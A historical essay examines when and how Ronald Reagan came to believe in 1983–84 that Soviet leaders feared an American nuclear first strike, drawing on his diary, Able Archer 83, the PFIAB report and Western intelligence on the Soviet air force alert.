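# Reagan's 1983 recognition that Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack

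## The events of 1983 and the questions they raise

Ronald Reagan, president of the United States from 1981 to 1989, spent his first years in office assuming that Soviet leaders knew his country would never start a nuclear war. In a passage of his memoirs reprinted by the National Security Archive (2016), a Washington research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, he described his surprise at learning that many of them feared it would. His diary shows an early sign of this change on 18 November 1983, when he called the Soviets "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. One week earlier NATO, the Western military alliance, had finished Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units had gone on alert around the same time. Historians call the wider period of Soviet alarm, from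 about 1981 to 1984, the war scare. They still disagree about how these events are connected and how much of the alarm was real.

### First strikes, preemption and short warning

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons or leadership before it can use those weapons. An example is a salvo of missiles that hits the enemy's silos, bomber bases and command bunkers in the opening minutes of a war. An army that fires one warhead to halt an invasion uses nuclear weapons first, but this is not a first strike because it leaves the invader's arsenal intact.

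Preemption means striking first because one believes the other side is about to attack. For example, a government might see on satellite images that a neighbour's crews are fuelling their missiles, and fire its own before the crews finish. A government can do this without wanting a war if it believes, perhaps wrongly, that one is coming.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to defend itself make another feel less safe. Europe had a textbook case by 1983. The Soviet Union had aimed new SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and NATO responded by planning to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there. Each side described its own missiles as protection and the other's as a threat.

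The Pershing II frightened Moscow mainly because of its speed. The National Security Archive (2013) puts its flight time from West Germany to Moscow at six minutes, compared with about half an hour for a missile fired from North America. In half an hour, radar crews can check a warning, an aide can wake the leader, the leader can decide, and the order can reach the launch crews, but six minutes may not be enough for all of these steps. Missiles in their silos might then survive with nobody left alive who could order their launch, which strategists call decapitation. Leaders who fear this can try to preserve their ability to retaliate by launching as soon as sensors report incoming missiles, or by striking first. Either way, a false alarm could start the war. In a study published by the National Security Archive (2025), CIA analysts judged that the Pershing II gave Soviet commanders an added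 incentive to preempt once they thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

American officials had already experienced a false warning of a Soviet attack. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report some 250 Soviet missiles in flight. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The false alarm came from military exercise tapes that someone had put into the warning computer.

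### The year in order

Yuri Andropov had led the Soviet Union since November 1982, after many years as chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. On 8 March 1983 Reagan told a convention of American evangelicals not to ignore "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". The phrase drew far more attention than the rest of the speech. Reagan also called for cuts in nuclear arsenals and their eventual elimination, as Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020).

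On 23 March Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences against ballistic missiles. He presented it as a safeguard. Soviet leaders had reason to see it as a threat, because a shield too leaky to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Andropov accused Reagan of inventing new ways to unleash a nuclear war in the hope of winning it. In April the US Pacific Fleet held a large exercise off the Soviet Far East, during which Navy fighters flew a mock bombing raid over a Soviet base in the Kuril Islands.

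On 2 June, Andropov told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador in Moscow, that war might not come through evil but "could happen through miscalculation". Historians disagree about what the remark shows. The National Security Archive treats it as first-hand evidence of Soviet concern about an American threat, while Miles places it among other signs that Andropov understood the risks soberly and wanted to talk. The remark fits both readings, since Andropov could have feared an accidental war without expecting a deliberate attack.

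On 1 September (31 August in Washington), a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into prohibited Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people aboard died. Later that month, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the chief of the East German secret police that Soviet authorities had been convinced the airliner was a reconnaissance plane.

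On the night of 26 September the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one missile from the United States, and then of four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the reports false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many missiles at once, he knew the system was new and had malfunctioned before, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later traced the fault to sunlight reflecting off high clouds beneath the satellites. The episode took place inside the Soviet warning service, so it helps in judging how dangerous the year was but does little to explain what Reagan came to think.

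In late October a bomb destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut, and American troops invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island where a Communist-led coup had ousted and killed the prime minister. According to Miles, the invasion made many people in the East, and some in the West, doubt their assumptions about American restraint.

Able Archer 83 followed in the second week of November. Later that month, American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. Gordon Barrass, who once served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, argues in an exchange of letters with Nate Jones of the National Security Archive that a surprise American attack would have begun with Pershing IIs, the first of which became operational only in December (Jones and Barrass, *War Scare*, 2017). Soviet leaders could dread the missiles before they arrived, but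 they had less reason to expect an attack in the week of Able Archer.

Several other people recur in the story. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, pressed for more dialogue with Moscow. Robert McFarlane had become national security adviser only in October, and Jack Matlock was the Soviet specialist on his staff. William Casey, the director of central intelligence, headed the CIA and oversaw the other American intelligence agencies. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, told them of mounting alarm in Moscow. He escaped to Britain in 1985.

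### What Able Archer 83 rehearsed

Every autumn NATO held a series of exercises called Autumn Forge. The 1983 series comprised six exercises and involved about 100,000 troops according to the Nuclear Museum, though a US Air Force magazine of the time reported 40,000. In the largest, Reforger, 170 flights carried some 19,000 American soldiers across the Atlantic in radio silence to fight a mock land war. Able Archer came last and simulated the point at which that war turned nuclear. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchanged messages and few or no troops moved. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, published a summary of Able Archer by Gregory Pedlow, the historian at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, along with after-action reports from the US Air Force.

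The planners called NATO "Blue" and a thinly disguised version of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact "Orange". In their backstory, which existed only on paper, a new leadership took over in the Kremlin in February 1983 and was soon backing Iran, Syria and South Yemen in proxy wars. Yugoslavia turned to the West for aid in August, and Orange invaded it. Orange troops entered Finland on 31 October, Norway the next day and West Germany on 4 November, and they used chemical weapons on 6 November. Blue was already losing when play began on 7 November.

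NATO's supreme commander, played by his deputy, asked that day for political guidance on nuclear weapons. On 8 November he asked to make "initial limited use" of them against fixed targets in Eastern Europe the next morning. The strikes did not stop Orange, so late on 9 November he requested a second round. The capitals approved it the next afternoon, and his headquarters carried it out on paper on the morning of 11 November. The exercise then ended on schedule.

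So NATO was rehearsing the first use of nuclear weapons by a retreating army, not a first strike. *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, notes the irony that some Soviet forces were meanwhile preparing for a sudden, decapitating blow. The exercise's scenario could worry a Soviet officer less than the possibility that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The Soviet Union had used exercises to bring troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968, and in the Warsaw Pact's war games NATO always attacked out of a large training manoeuvre. Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, complained that November that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" (translated by the National Security Archive, 2018). Caspar Weinberger, his American counterpart, later conceded that the line between a realistic exercise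 and preparations for an attack "is sometimes quite blurred".

British officials listed the exercise's new features in a March 1984 report, quoted in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations 1981–1988 Volume IV*. NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to subordinate units. In earlier years, forces began the exercise at General Alert, the highest level. In 1983, a series of messages before the exercise moved them from normal readiness to General Alert in phases. This happened only in the messages, and no real unit changed its readiness. A Soviet listener who intercepted the messages without knowing that would have heard NATO preparing for war, in unfamiliar formats.

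Jones adds that staffs moved to an alternate war headquarters, wearing helmets and gas masks, and that participants several times called B-52 bomber flights "strikes", a slip that Air Force reviewers thought eavesdroppers might misread. Other details suggest that the exercise was not unusually provocative. The supreme commander had decided beforehand to reduce the nuclear exchange, and Pedlow found less nuclear play than in previous years. The British stressed that it remained entirely a command-post exercise. Jones disputes this, citing an American sergeant's recollection that missile launchers deployed to woods near Ulm. Barrass replies that the sergeant gave no date and that the launchers would have carried an older Pershing, which could not reach the Soviet Union.

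### When the exercise took place

Published accounts date Able Archer 83 to either 7–11 November or 2–11 November. The shorter span has better support. It appears in the US Air Force Seventh Air Division's report of 1 December 1983, in Pedlow's summary from NATO's files, and in the 1990 study of the war scare by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which advises the White House on intelligence.

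The longer span comes from the British report of March 1984. The State Department's historians use its starting date in their own narrative, then quote the PFIAB's dates a page later without comment. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, also put "2–11 November 1983" in the title of a message about Soviet aircraft on alert, but those dates could equally refer to the alert or the exercise. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, recalled in a 1989 memorandum that exercise play began on 3 November. The State Department printed the memorandum in a 2021 volume and later removed it.

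Barrass, who prefers the longer span, explains the different start dates. The nuclear-release part began on 7 November and the fictional fighting on 4 November, while the Soviet General Staff had set 2 November for some of its forces to go on higher alert. The messages that moved NATO's forces up through the alert phases presumably also went out before 7 November, which would help explain why British officials chose an earlier start.

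The exercise proper therefore ran from 7 to 11 November, which means that the Soviet alert began about five days before NATO started to rehearse nuclear release. Soviet commanders were acting in anticipation or on the preliminary traffic, and cannot have been reacting to the simulated strikes.

### Four separate questions

Popular accounts tend to present these events as a single sequence in which NATO held an exercise, Moscow panicked, Western spies found out, and a shaken Reagan changed course. Lewis (2026), in *Unfriendly Exchange*, a review of journalist Michael Dobbs's new history of the year, cautions that nobody experienced the story in that order. He suspects there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side, while the Americans took the signs of it for propaganda. Each step in the sequence is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

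Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack depends on which leaders and what kind of fear. Few historians deny that Soviet leaders were uneasy about American intentions for years, but that is different from believing in November 1983 that the Able Archer exercise hid a real strike. Miles, working from Warsaw Pact archives, accepts that they were uneasy but not that they believed this. The PFIAB had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets but found the depth of the worry "difficult to gauge".

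Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack is a separate question from whether Western intelligence knew of such a fear. Analysts can miss a real fear or report one that never existed. Miles warns that even if some American officials believed their Soviet counterparts were frightened, it does not follow that the Soviets were.

The events raise the question of what Reagan believed and when, since a president may know less than his agencies or believe something they reject. The State Department's historians looked for papers that told Reagan or his senior advisers about the Soviet alert at the time, and found only one item, in an intelligence digest of 10 November. Reagan could have been right about a fear that his own analysts dismissed, or Moscow could equally have staged that fear to deceive him.

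Reagan wrote the diary entry a week after the exercise, but the timing alone does not show that the exercise caused his belief that Soviet leaders feared an attack. He had been talking to Shultz that same week about a private channel to Moscow, and travellers were returning from the Soviet Union with reports of great anxiety there. The State Department's historians, who had access to the classified files, wrote that what prompted him "remains unclear".

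## What Reagan wrote, said and did

Reagan kept a diary throughout his presidency. He wrote it quickly, mostly listing the day's appointments and occasionally adding an opinion. He wrote the late 1983 entries years before Able Archer 83 was known outside a few government offices, so the diary is better evidence of his beliefs about Soviet fear than anything he or his staff remembered later. The evidence is limited, though, because on most of the relevant days he wrote only a sentence or two about the subject.

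### Overtures before November 1983

Reagan had been trying to meet a Soviet leader since his first months in office. In 1981, while recovering from the attempt on his life that March, he wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, Andropov's predecessor, and proposed a meeting in the interests of world peace. According to an essay from the Virginia Military Institute, nothing came of it. In January 1983 he signed a directive that set a fixed agenda of arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations for his dealings with Moscow. The State Department uses the directive as the starting point of its documentary volume. At the end of that month Vice President George Bush read out a letter in Berlin in which Reagan offered to meet Andropov "wherever and whenever he wants". In the text published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan proposed that they use the meeting to sign a ban on both countries'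 land-based intermediate-range missiles. Only the Soviet Union had deployed any by then, so the ban would have required more of Andropov than of Reagan.

In his *Letter to Yuriy Andropov* (1983) of 17 June, Reagan congratulated Andropov on a new title and hoped that they could move toward ending "force and threats of force" in international disputes. Matlock's *Summitry* (1983), a reply to a memorandum from Casey on the subject, shows that the White House was discussing a summit by 7 July. A draft of 7 August, which the Reagan Library holds as *Reply to Andropov Letter* (1983), included an optional sentence saying that the use of force "stimulates apprehensions which motivate and fuel the arms race". The drafters offered this as a softer way to complain about Soviet interference in other countries, so the apprehensions they had in mind were the ones that Moscow caused, although the wording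 comes close to describing the security dilemma.

Reagan could have made these overtures without believing that Soviet leaders feared an American attack, but they show that he wanted to talk before the exercise. Matlock later emphasised this in his history of the period, *Reagan and Gorbachev* (Random House). He opens with conciliatory remarks from Reagan's first eighteen months and calls it a myth that the president became interested in serious negotiation only in his second term. Matlock helped make the policy, so he has a reason to present it as consistent, but he concedes that Reagan also said less conciliatory things. In June 1982, for example, Reagan told the British Parliament that Marxism-Leninism would end on "the ash-heap of history". The historian John Lewis Gaddis judges, in an extract titled *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*, that nothing could have been better calculated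 to feed the anxieties Soviet leaders already felt.

### The diary in October and November

On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. ABC planned to show it on 20 November. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, Reagan wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had not sold any of its 25 advertising spots and thought he could see why. He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure that a nuclear war never happened. Historians dispute how much the film moved him in the longer run. That day, it strengthened both his horror of nuclear war and his commitment to his existing policy, and he wrote nothing about what Soviet leaders might feel.

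The next relevant entry is from 16 November, five weeks later and two days after Reagan returned from a trip to Asia. He noted a meeting with Shultz about "a pipe line outside the bureaucracy" for direct contact with the Soviets, but gave no reason for wanting one. He also wrote about the Marines in Beirut, a loan to Brazil and the rules for syndicating television shows, and recorded that the Italian parliament had voted by a landslide for the deployment of the new American missiles.

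That same day, in a memorandum addressed to Reagan ahead of the meeting with Shultz and printed by the State Department, McFarlane had written that analysts and observers back from the Soviet Union "reported uniformly a high level of anxiety". This is vaguer than a report that Soviet leaders expected a first strike, but it could plausibly have prompted what Reagan himself wrote about Soviet anxiety two days later.

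On 18 November Reagan and Shultz talked again, about setting up "a little in house group of experts" on the Soviet Union who could help to open channels. Reagan's reason was that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that the administration ought to tell them, "without being in any way soft on them", that nobody in Washington intended to attack. He added, "What the h--l have they got that anyone would want."

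Accounts of Reagan's change of mind rely mainly on these few lines. Reagan wrote "I feel", and he gave the thought as an explanation for a plan he was already making. He did not write that he was surprised or frightened, or that he had just learned something. He also did not mention an exercise, Soviet aircraft on alert or an intelligence report.

The word "paranoid" suggests that Reagan took the fear to be real but groundless. This fits his proposal that someone tell the Soviets they were mistaken. He did not consider whether American missiles might have given them cause. His last remark, asking what the Soviets have that anyone would want, is a good answer to someone who fears invasion, because invaders want land, oil or factories. But it doesn't address the fear of a first strike, which would target Soviet missiles and command posts whether or not the country had anything worth taking.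 In November 1983 Reagan had noticed that the Soviets were afraid, but he seems not to have understood the reasoning that led a man like Andropov to that fear.

In the same entry, Reagan also planned to publicly defend the policies the Soviets said they feared. Shultz was to appear on ABC right after the film that Sunday, and Reagan wrote that the administration would "take it over" and tell viewers it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

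He also had "a most sobering experience" in the Situation Room, where Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed him on the full American plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He had asked for the plan in October 1981, and the chiefs had worked on it for two years. The entry mentions the briefing after the remark about the Soviets. Reagan apparently wrote the entry in stages during the day, since he first noted that he would go up to Capitol Hill later and then added that this had changed. If the entry follows the order of the day, he had formed his opinion of the Soviets before the briefing, so the briefing did not prompt it, though it could easily have turned his thoughts to their fears.

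### The January speech and the letters to Chernenko

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised address on relations with the Soviet Union, which he had called an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelicals ten months earlier. He named realism, strength and dialogue as the principles of his policy and said that disliking each other's systems was no reason for the two sides to refuse to talk. He ended by imagining a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from a storm with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding they had plenty in common.

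The speech is better evidence about the administration than about Reagan's private beliefs. According to a research guide from the Reagan Library, it came out of a review of Soviet policy that Shultz and McFarlane began in late 1983, much of it in Saturday meetings. In *Draft Presidential Speech on U.S.-Soviet Relations*, Matlock sent McFarlane a text in mid-December that he thought was "in pretty good shape". He had coordinated it with Richard Burt, the senior State Department official for Europe, but the White House speechwriters had not yet seen it. Shultz hoped that Reagan would deliver it on 20 December, and Matlock was revising a letter to Andropov to go with it.

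Within a month of the diary entry, the administration was moving in the direction Reagan had wanted. But diplomats drafted his speech, and their argument did not depend on Soviet fear. Reagan told his audience that the United States was in its strongest position in years to build a working relationship with Moscow. He presented American rearmament as what had made talks possible, and a listener would not have gathered that it might also have caused undeserved fear.

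Andropov died on 9 February. On 13 February the Central Committee chose Konstantin Chernenko to succeed him, and the next day Bush, in Moscow for the funeral, handed Chernenko a letter from Reagan. The State Department's *February 1984–June 1984*, a chapter of its documentary history, shows how closely Reagan followed subsequent developments. When Chernenko replied in a letter McFarlane described as generally moderate in tone, Reagan decided to work out the answer with only Bush, Shultz, McFarlane and Weinberger, and "no bureaucracy". On 2 March, after a secret meeting with a slightly larger group, he wrote that he was convinced the time had come to meet Chernenko, "along about July". Lower-level meetings would come first, on business suspended since the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner. Chernenko wrote again on 19 March, and Reagan noted in the margin that the letter called for "a very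 well thought out reply" and more than a routine acknowledgement.

Reagan was more eager for a summit than much of his staff. McFarlane wanted to be forthcoming while making "no preemptive concessions". Sven Kraemer, an arms-control specialist on the National Security Council staff, objected when a colleague suggested that a summit might be possible, and warned the colleague to "watch for the end run!" What Reagan wrote to and about Chernenko in these weeks shows that he was eager to meet, but he had felt that way since 1981, so not every sign of eagerness is evidence that he now thought the Soviets were afraid.

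### Doubt in the spring of 1984

On 28 March Arthur Hartman, the American ambassador in Moscow, came to the Oval Office. Reagan had two index cards with three questions printed on them. The last was whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or whether "all the huffing and puffing" was just propaganda. Jones, who found the cards, considers this the central question of the war scare.

The question is odd if Reagan had made up his mind in November. The simplest reading is that he hadn't, or that he had since heard arguments against the idea and wanted the opinion of someone who lived in Moscow. But the cards were talking points and survive in Matlock's files, so a staff member may well have written them. Reagan may also have thought he knew the answer and meant the question to get Hartman talking. Nobody has found a record of Hartman's reply. In his diary Reagan wrote only that Hartman was a fine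 ambassador and that it had been good "to pick his brains". The cards are good evidence that people in the White House still considered the matter open four months after the November diary entry, but weaker evidence of what Reagan himself thought.

Reagan's own doubt is clearer in his 14 June entry, reprinted by the National Security Archive (2013). He had been discussing a meeting with Chernenko and had "a gut feeling" that he should go ahead. He thought Chernenko's latest letter supported his idea that, while Americans still believed "with some good reason" that the Soviets were plotting against them, "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to go "face to face & explore this with them".

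The June entry is less certain than the one of 18 November and shows more understanding. It adds a "maybe" and the idea that the Soviets could be both hostile and frightened, as one would expect in a security dilemma. Reagan had attributed their fear to something wrong with them in November, but now he allowed that the United States might look like a threat to them. He came closer here to seeing his own country from Moscow's point of view than anywhere else in the diary of these months.

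Five days later Casey sent the president and his most senior advisers a memorandum, "US/Soviet Tension". He introduced it as "a rather stunning array of indicators" that Soviet policy was becoming more aggressive. The indicators included submarine deployments, a delay in troop rotation and the end of the army's help with the harvest. According to the 1990 PFIAB report, the Soviet army had last withheld that help before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

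Casey wrote in the memorandum that bluster is meant to impose a heavy burden on the opponent while the blusterer bears little or none. A newspaper article about the danger of war costs almost nothing to print, but keeping conscripts beyond their time and leaving farms short of workers at harvest is expensive. A government that only wanted to frighten West European voters would have little reason to do these things. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal, one that a state would be unlikely to take if it did not mean what the act suggests. Casey concluded that the military's behaviour lent "a dimension of genuineness to the Soviet expressions of concern".

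His own analysts had just completed an estimate that reached the opposite conclusion. The next day, two of its main drafters suggested that he tell colleagues he had not meant to imply any immediate danger. At the State Department, Kelly and Montgomery told Shultz in *CIA Study of Indicators of Increased Soviet Aggressiveness* that they had "serious reservations" about the memorandum's tone and method, and called it a shotgun listing of reports.

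Reagan took it more seriously. According to the PFIAB report, he "expressed surprise" on reading the memorandum and described the events as "really scary". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year effort to have it declassified.

That phrase doesn't quite prove that the president grasped how frightened the Soviets had been, though the many retellings that quote it usually treat it as proof. The PFIAB's staff wrote it down nearly six years later, after reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, so it is a report of what Reagan said and may rely on someone's memory. It is also unclear what scared him. Casey had presented his list as evidence of growing Soviet aggressiveness and argued only towards the end that some of the fear behind it might be real. A reader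 could find submarines on the move and troops held in place really scary without thinking about Soviet fear.

Reagan cannot have got the idea that the Soviets were afraid from the memorandum, because he had already written it in his diary on 14 June and called it his own. He may have learned the military details from the memorandum. If those details surprised him in June 1984, he probably had not known them in November 1983.

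### The memoir

The usual story takes Reagan's shock from his 1990 memoir, *An American Life*. On pages 588 and 589 he wrote that three years had taught him "something surprising about the Russians": many of the most senior figures in Moscow "were genuinely afraid of America and Americans". He added, "Perhaps this shouldn't have surprised me, but it did." He thought that in his first years in Washington many in the administration "took it for granted" that the Russians, like the Americans, considered an American first strike unthinkable. He then began to realise that many Soviet officials saw the United States as one of the "potential aggressors who might hurl nuclear weapons at them in a first strike". If so, he was "even more anxious" to get a Soviet leader alone in a room and convince him that he had nothing to fear.

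The memoir passage adds Reagan's earlier assumption, which the diary entries lack. The entry of 18 November does not show whether he had changed his mind or was repeating a long-held view. The assumption is believable because others in Washington shared it. The PFIAB called it an "especially grave error" to suppose that the Kremlin must know America would not start a third world war simply because Americans knew it. The memoir also specifies a nuclear first strike, while the diary mentions only a fear of "being attacked".

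But the passage's timing is hard to reconcile with events. "Three years" would put the lesson at about the start of 1984, close to the diary entry. Yet Reagan said he learned it through "experience" with Soviet leaders and with heads of state who knew them, and as president he met no senior Soviet leader until Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, visited the White House in September 1984. His first summit, with Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva, was in November 1985. He had presumably heard a good deal from other heads of government by the end of 1983, but his experience with Soviet leaders must have come mostly later, and the memoir places it in the earlier period.

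By 1990 Reagan had held four summits with Gorbachev and signed a treaty abolishing the missiles that had raised tensions in 1983, so he may well have remembered his first inkling of Soviet fear as a bigger moment than it was. Ghostwriters also wrote part of *An American Life*, according to the introduction to *Reagan, in His Own Hand*, a collection of his writings excerpted by Bookreporter. The passage could still be true, but it is poor evidence of exactly what he was thinking in one week of November 1983. He did not mention Able Archer there either.

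Elsewhere in the memoir he also described worrying about having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip" on a radar screen and perhaps unleash Armageddon. Jones reads this as a sign that Reagan grasped the danger of short warning times, which the Pershing II posed to Moscow. But Reagan was imagining his own predicament in Washington. He knew enough to work out why a Soviet leader would dread such a missile, but he did not say whether he made the connection at the time.

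The war scare itself may not have been a major concern for Reagan, judging by his diary for 1987. On 21 July that year he met Gordievsky, the KGB officer who had reported it to the British. In the entry, published with some passages cut at the request of the National Security Council, Reagan wrote about Gordievsky's defection and about trying to help get Gordievsky's wife and two little girls out of the Soviet Union.

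### Was it a rapid revision?

The political scientist Beth Fischer called the change "the Reagan reversal". American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* summarises her book of that name as arguing that Reagan was backing away from his hard line by January 1984 because he increasingly saw that confrontation could end in nuclear war. But the dates support a slower and less clear-cut change in his belief about Soviet leaders' fear of an attack.

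The entry of 18 November shows that Reagan held the belief by then, but not when he acquired it. He might have picked it up that week from McFarlane's memorandum or in conversation, as McFarlane later claimed in one of several conflicting recollections, or he might have been coming round to it since the summer. His belief wavered after the entry. The cards for Hartman treat it as an open question, and in June Reagan wrote "maybe" and was reportedly surprised by Casey's list. Even the memoir, which speaks of surprise, describes a gradual process in which "the more experience" he had, the more he "began to realize".

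It is quite possible that Reagan was sure from November on that the Soviets were nervous, and was unsure only whether they seriously expected a nuclear attack. That would reconcile the confident entry with the later questions. It would also mean that he quickly recognised a general nervousness but took much longer to recognise the more specific and more dangerous fear.

Reagan's beliefs can be dated only roughly from a few lines in a diary, partly because he was hard to know. The historian Melvyn Leffler describes him as convivial and courteous but also "opaque, remote, distant, and inscrutable", and quotes his wife Nancy on the wall around him. "Rapid revision" fits the record if it means that within about three years of taking office he said something about the Soviets that he had previously thought absurd, but not if it means that the exercise, or any other single event, settled the question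 for him in November 1983. He had a hunch, and for much of the following year he looked for someone who could tell him whether it was right.

### What he changed and what he left alone

The most visible change was in the tone of Reagan's set speeches on the Soviet Union, which gave more room to common interests after January 1984. The administration also began using different channels to talk to the Soviets. In February Matlock went to Moscow with Bush and met a senior party official inside the Central Committee building, which he had been trying to enter since he was first posted to Moscow in 1961. In March he met another Soviet contact, Stanislav Menshikov, in the bar of a New York hotel, and was struck by "the total lack of polemics". Reagan initialled the record of that conversation, so he was following these contacts himself.

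The two governments also made some progress on smaller matters. Shultz reported in March that the Soviet ambassador was keen to discuss cultural exchanges and consulates in New York and Kiev. This was partly a matter of repairing the damage done when the United States closed consulates and suspended exchanges. A chapter published by the Hoover Institution argues that the decision had worked against American interests, noting that when the handful of Soviet consular officials left New York, more than 700 other Soviet officials stayed.

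Above all, Reagan pressed for a meeting with the Soviet leader. In January 1983 he offered to meet Andropov to sign an arms agreement on American terms. By June 1984 he wanted to meet Chernenko to find out whether the Soviets were afraid. They never met, because Chernenko died in March 1985.

The weapons programmes went ahead after the diary entry. The Pershing II missiles began to arrive within days, and the Soviets walked out of the Geneva talks on 23 November. There is no sign that Reagan considered delaying the deployment to ease Soviet fears, though this was the obvious time to do so. The wider build-up also continued, and Gaddis notes that the Pentagon's budget almost doubled between 1980 and 1985.

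Missile defence is the clearest case, because a Soviet offer tested the point. At the end of June 1984 Moscow proposed talks in Vienna on weapons in space. Reagan's government agreed to come without preconditions, but wanted to discuss offensive missiles as well. According to the State Department's *June 1984–October 1984*, two members of the National Security Council staff advised on 2 July that the United States was "in a very strong position" and should "take every step to keep the pressure on". Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, noted on 16 July that an offer to negotiate on the Strategic Defense Initiative was unacceptable to Weinberger, "and probably to the President too". He thought that without such an offer the Soviets were unlikely to negotiate on the offensive weapons that Washington cared about. Before the end of July Chernenko wrote that the American position made the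 talks impossible.

Reagan probably saw no contradiction in this. He had written in November that the Soviets needed reassurance and that he could give it without being soft on them, and he believed that American strength had brought them to negotiate. If their fear was a misunderstanding, he could relieve it by explaining American intentions, without giving up any weapons. But a Soviet planner who counted missiles and paid little attention to speeches would have seen almost no change in America between 1983 and 1984.

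Reagan's change of tone was not complete. On 11 August 1984, while preparing for a radio address at his ranch, he joked to the people in the room that he had outlawed Russia and that the bombing would begin in five minutes. The remark was not broadcast live, but a recording leaked and the Soviet government protested. Less than two months earlier, Reagan had written that the Soviets might be scared of him. The joke works only if nobody could seriously expect an American first strike, an assumption he had, by his own later account, already given up.

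## What Western intelligence saw and how it judged it

When Reagan wrote in November 1983 that the Soviets were paranoid about being attacked, American intelligence officers had already detected part of an unusual alert in the Soviet air force. Six months later, their analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reexamined the files and concluded that the analysts had been far too sure. It agreed with them on most of what Soviet forces had done in November, but disagreed about what a frightened government would have done and how much of it the West would have noticed.

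### The Soviet alert

On the evening of 2 November the fighter-bomber divisions of the Soviet air force in East Germany went on heightened alert. Extra staff were to man the command posts around the clock. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it at thirty minutes' notice to "destroy first-line enemy targets". In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) calculated that at least 108 aircraft would have been on alert if the order applied equally to the whole force. That number comes from the wording of the order, not a count of armed aircraft.

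The National Security Agency reported the alert on the evening of 4 November, about fifty hours after it began, and Perroots read the report the next morning. In a later intercept, a squadron at Neuruppin, near Berlin, asked to fly without its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts guessed that the crews were loading "a warload", a combination of weapons they had never carried before.

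*Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) interprets the unfamiliar load at Neuruppin as nuclear bombs. A reply published the next month in War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake* (2021), rejects that reading because it goes beyond the incomplete information available. The objection is fair for Neuruppin, because the load could have been conventional. But the PFIAB's account, which the State Department published with many cuts, describes helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. That makes nuclear loading more plausible. The cuts leave it unclear which units received the weapons and whether crews attached any to aircraft.

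From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force also stopped flying, except to gather intelligence. The PFIAB thought this stand-down was probably meant to make as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence flights over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers, probably to see whether American warships were moving forward. The board took the extra flights as a sign of serious Soviet doubt about the exercise's purpose. They could also reflect professional curiosity, since NATO was trying out new procedures that Soviet signals officers would have wanted to record.

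Around 9 November overhead photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air-defence alert at a base in East Germany, and the Americans raised a single warning indicator. The next day the National Intelligence Daily, a digest for senior officials, reported the alert in *USSR-East Germany Air Units Alerted* (1983). The item described the alert as a response to Able Archer that was expected to last until the following day. It added that Soviet commanders had orders to do everything "quietly under the guise of routine training".

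The most alarming report came on 2 December, three weeks after the exercise ended. The National Security Agency had learned that Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, had also put every unit of the 4th Air Army in Poland on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The information circulated slowly because its source was so sensitive. Perroots wrote that, together with the reports from East Germany, it made "a much more ominous picture". Soviet flying had already returned to normal on 11 November.

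### Perroots's advice

After reading the first report, Perroots told General Billy Minter, commander of US Air Forces in Europe, that the activity in East Germany was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether he should raise the readiness of his real forces. Perroots replied that they should watch carefully, but that there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture". Minter had the authority to order an alert himself but did not do so.

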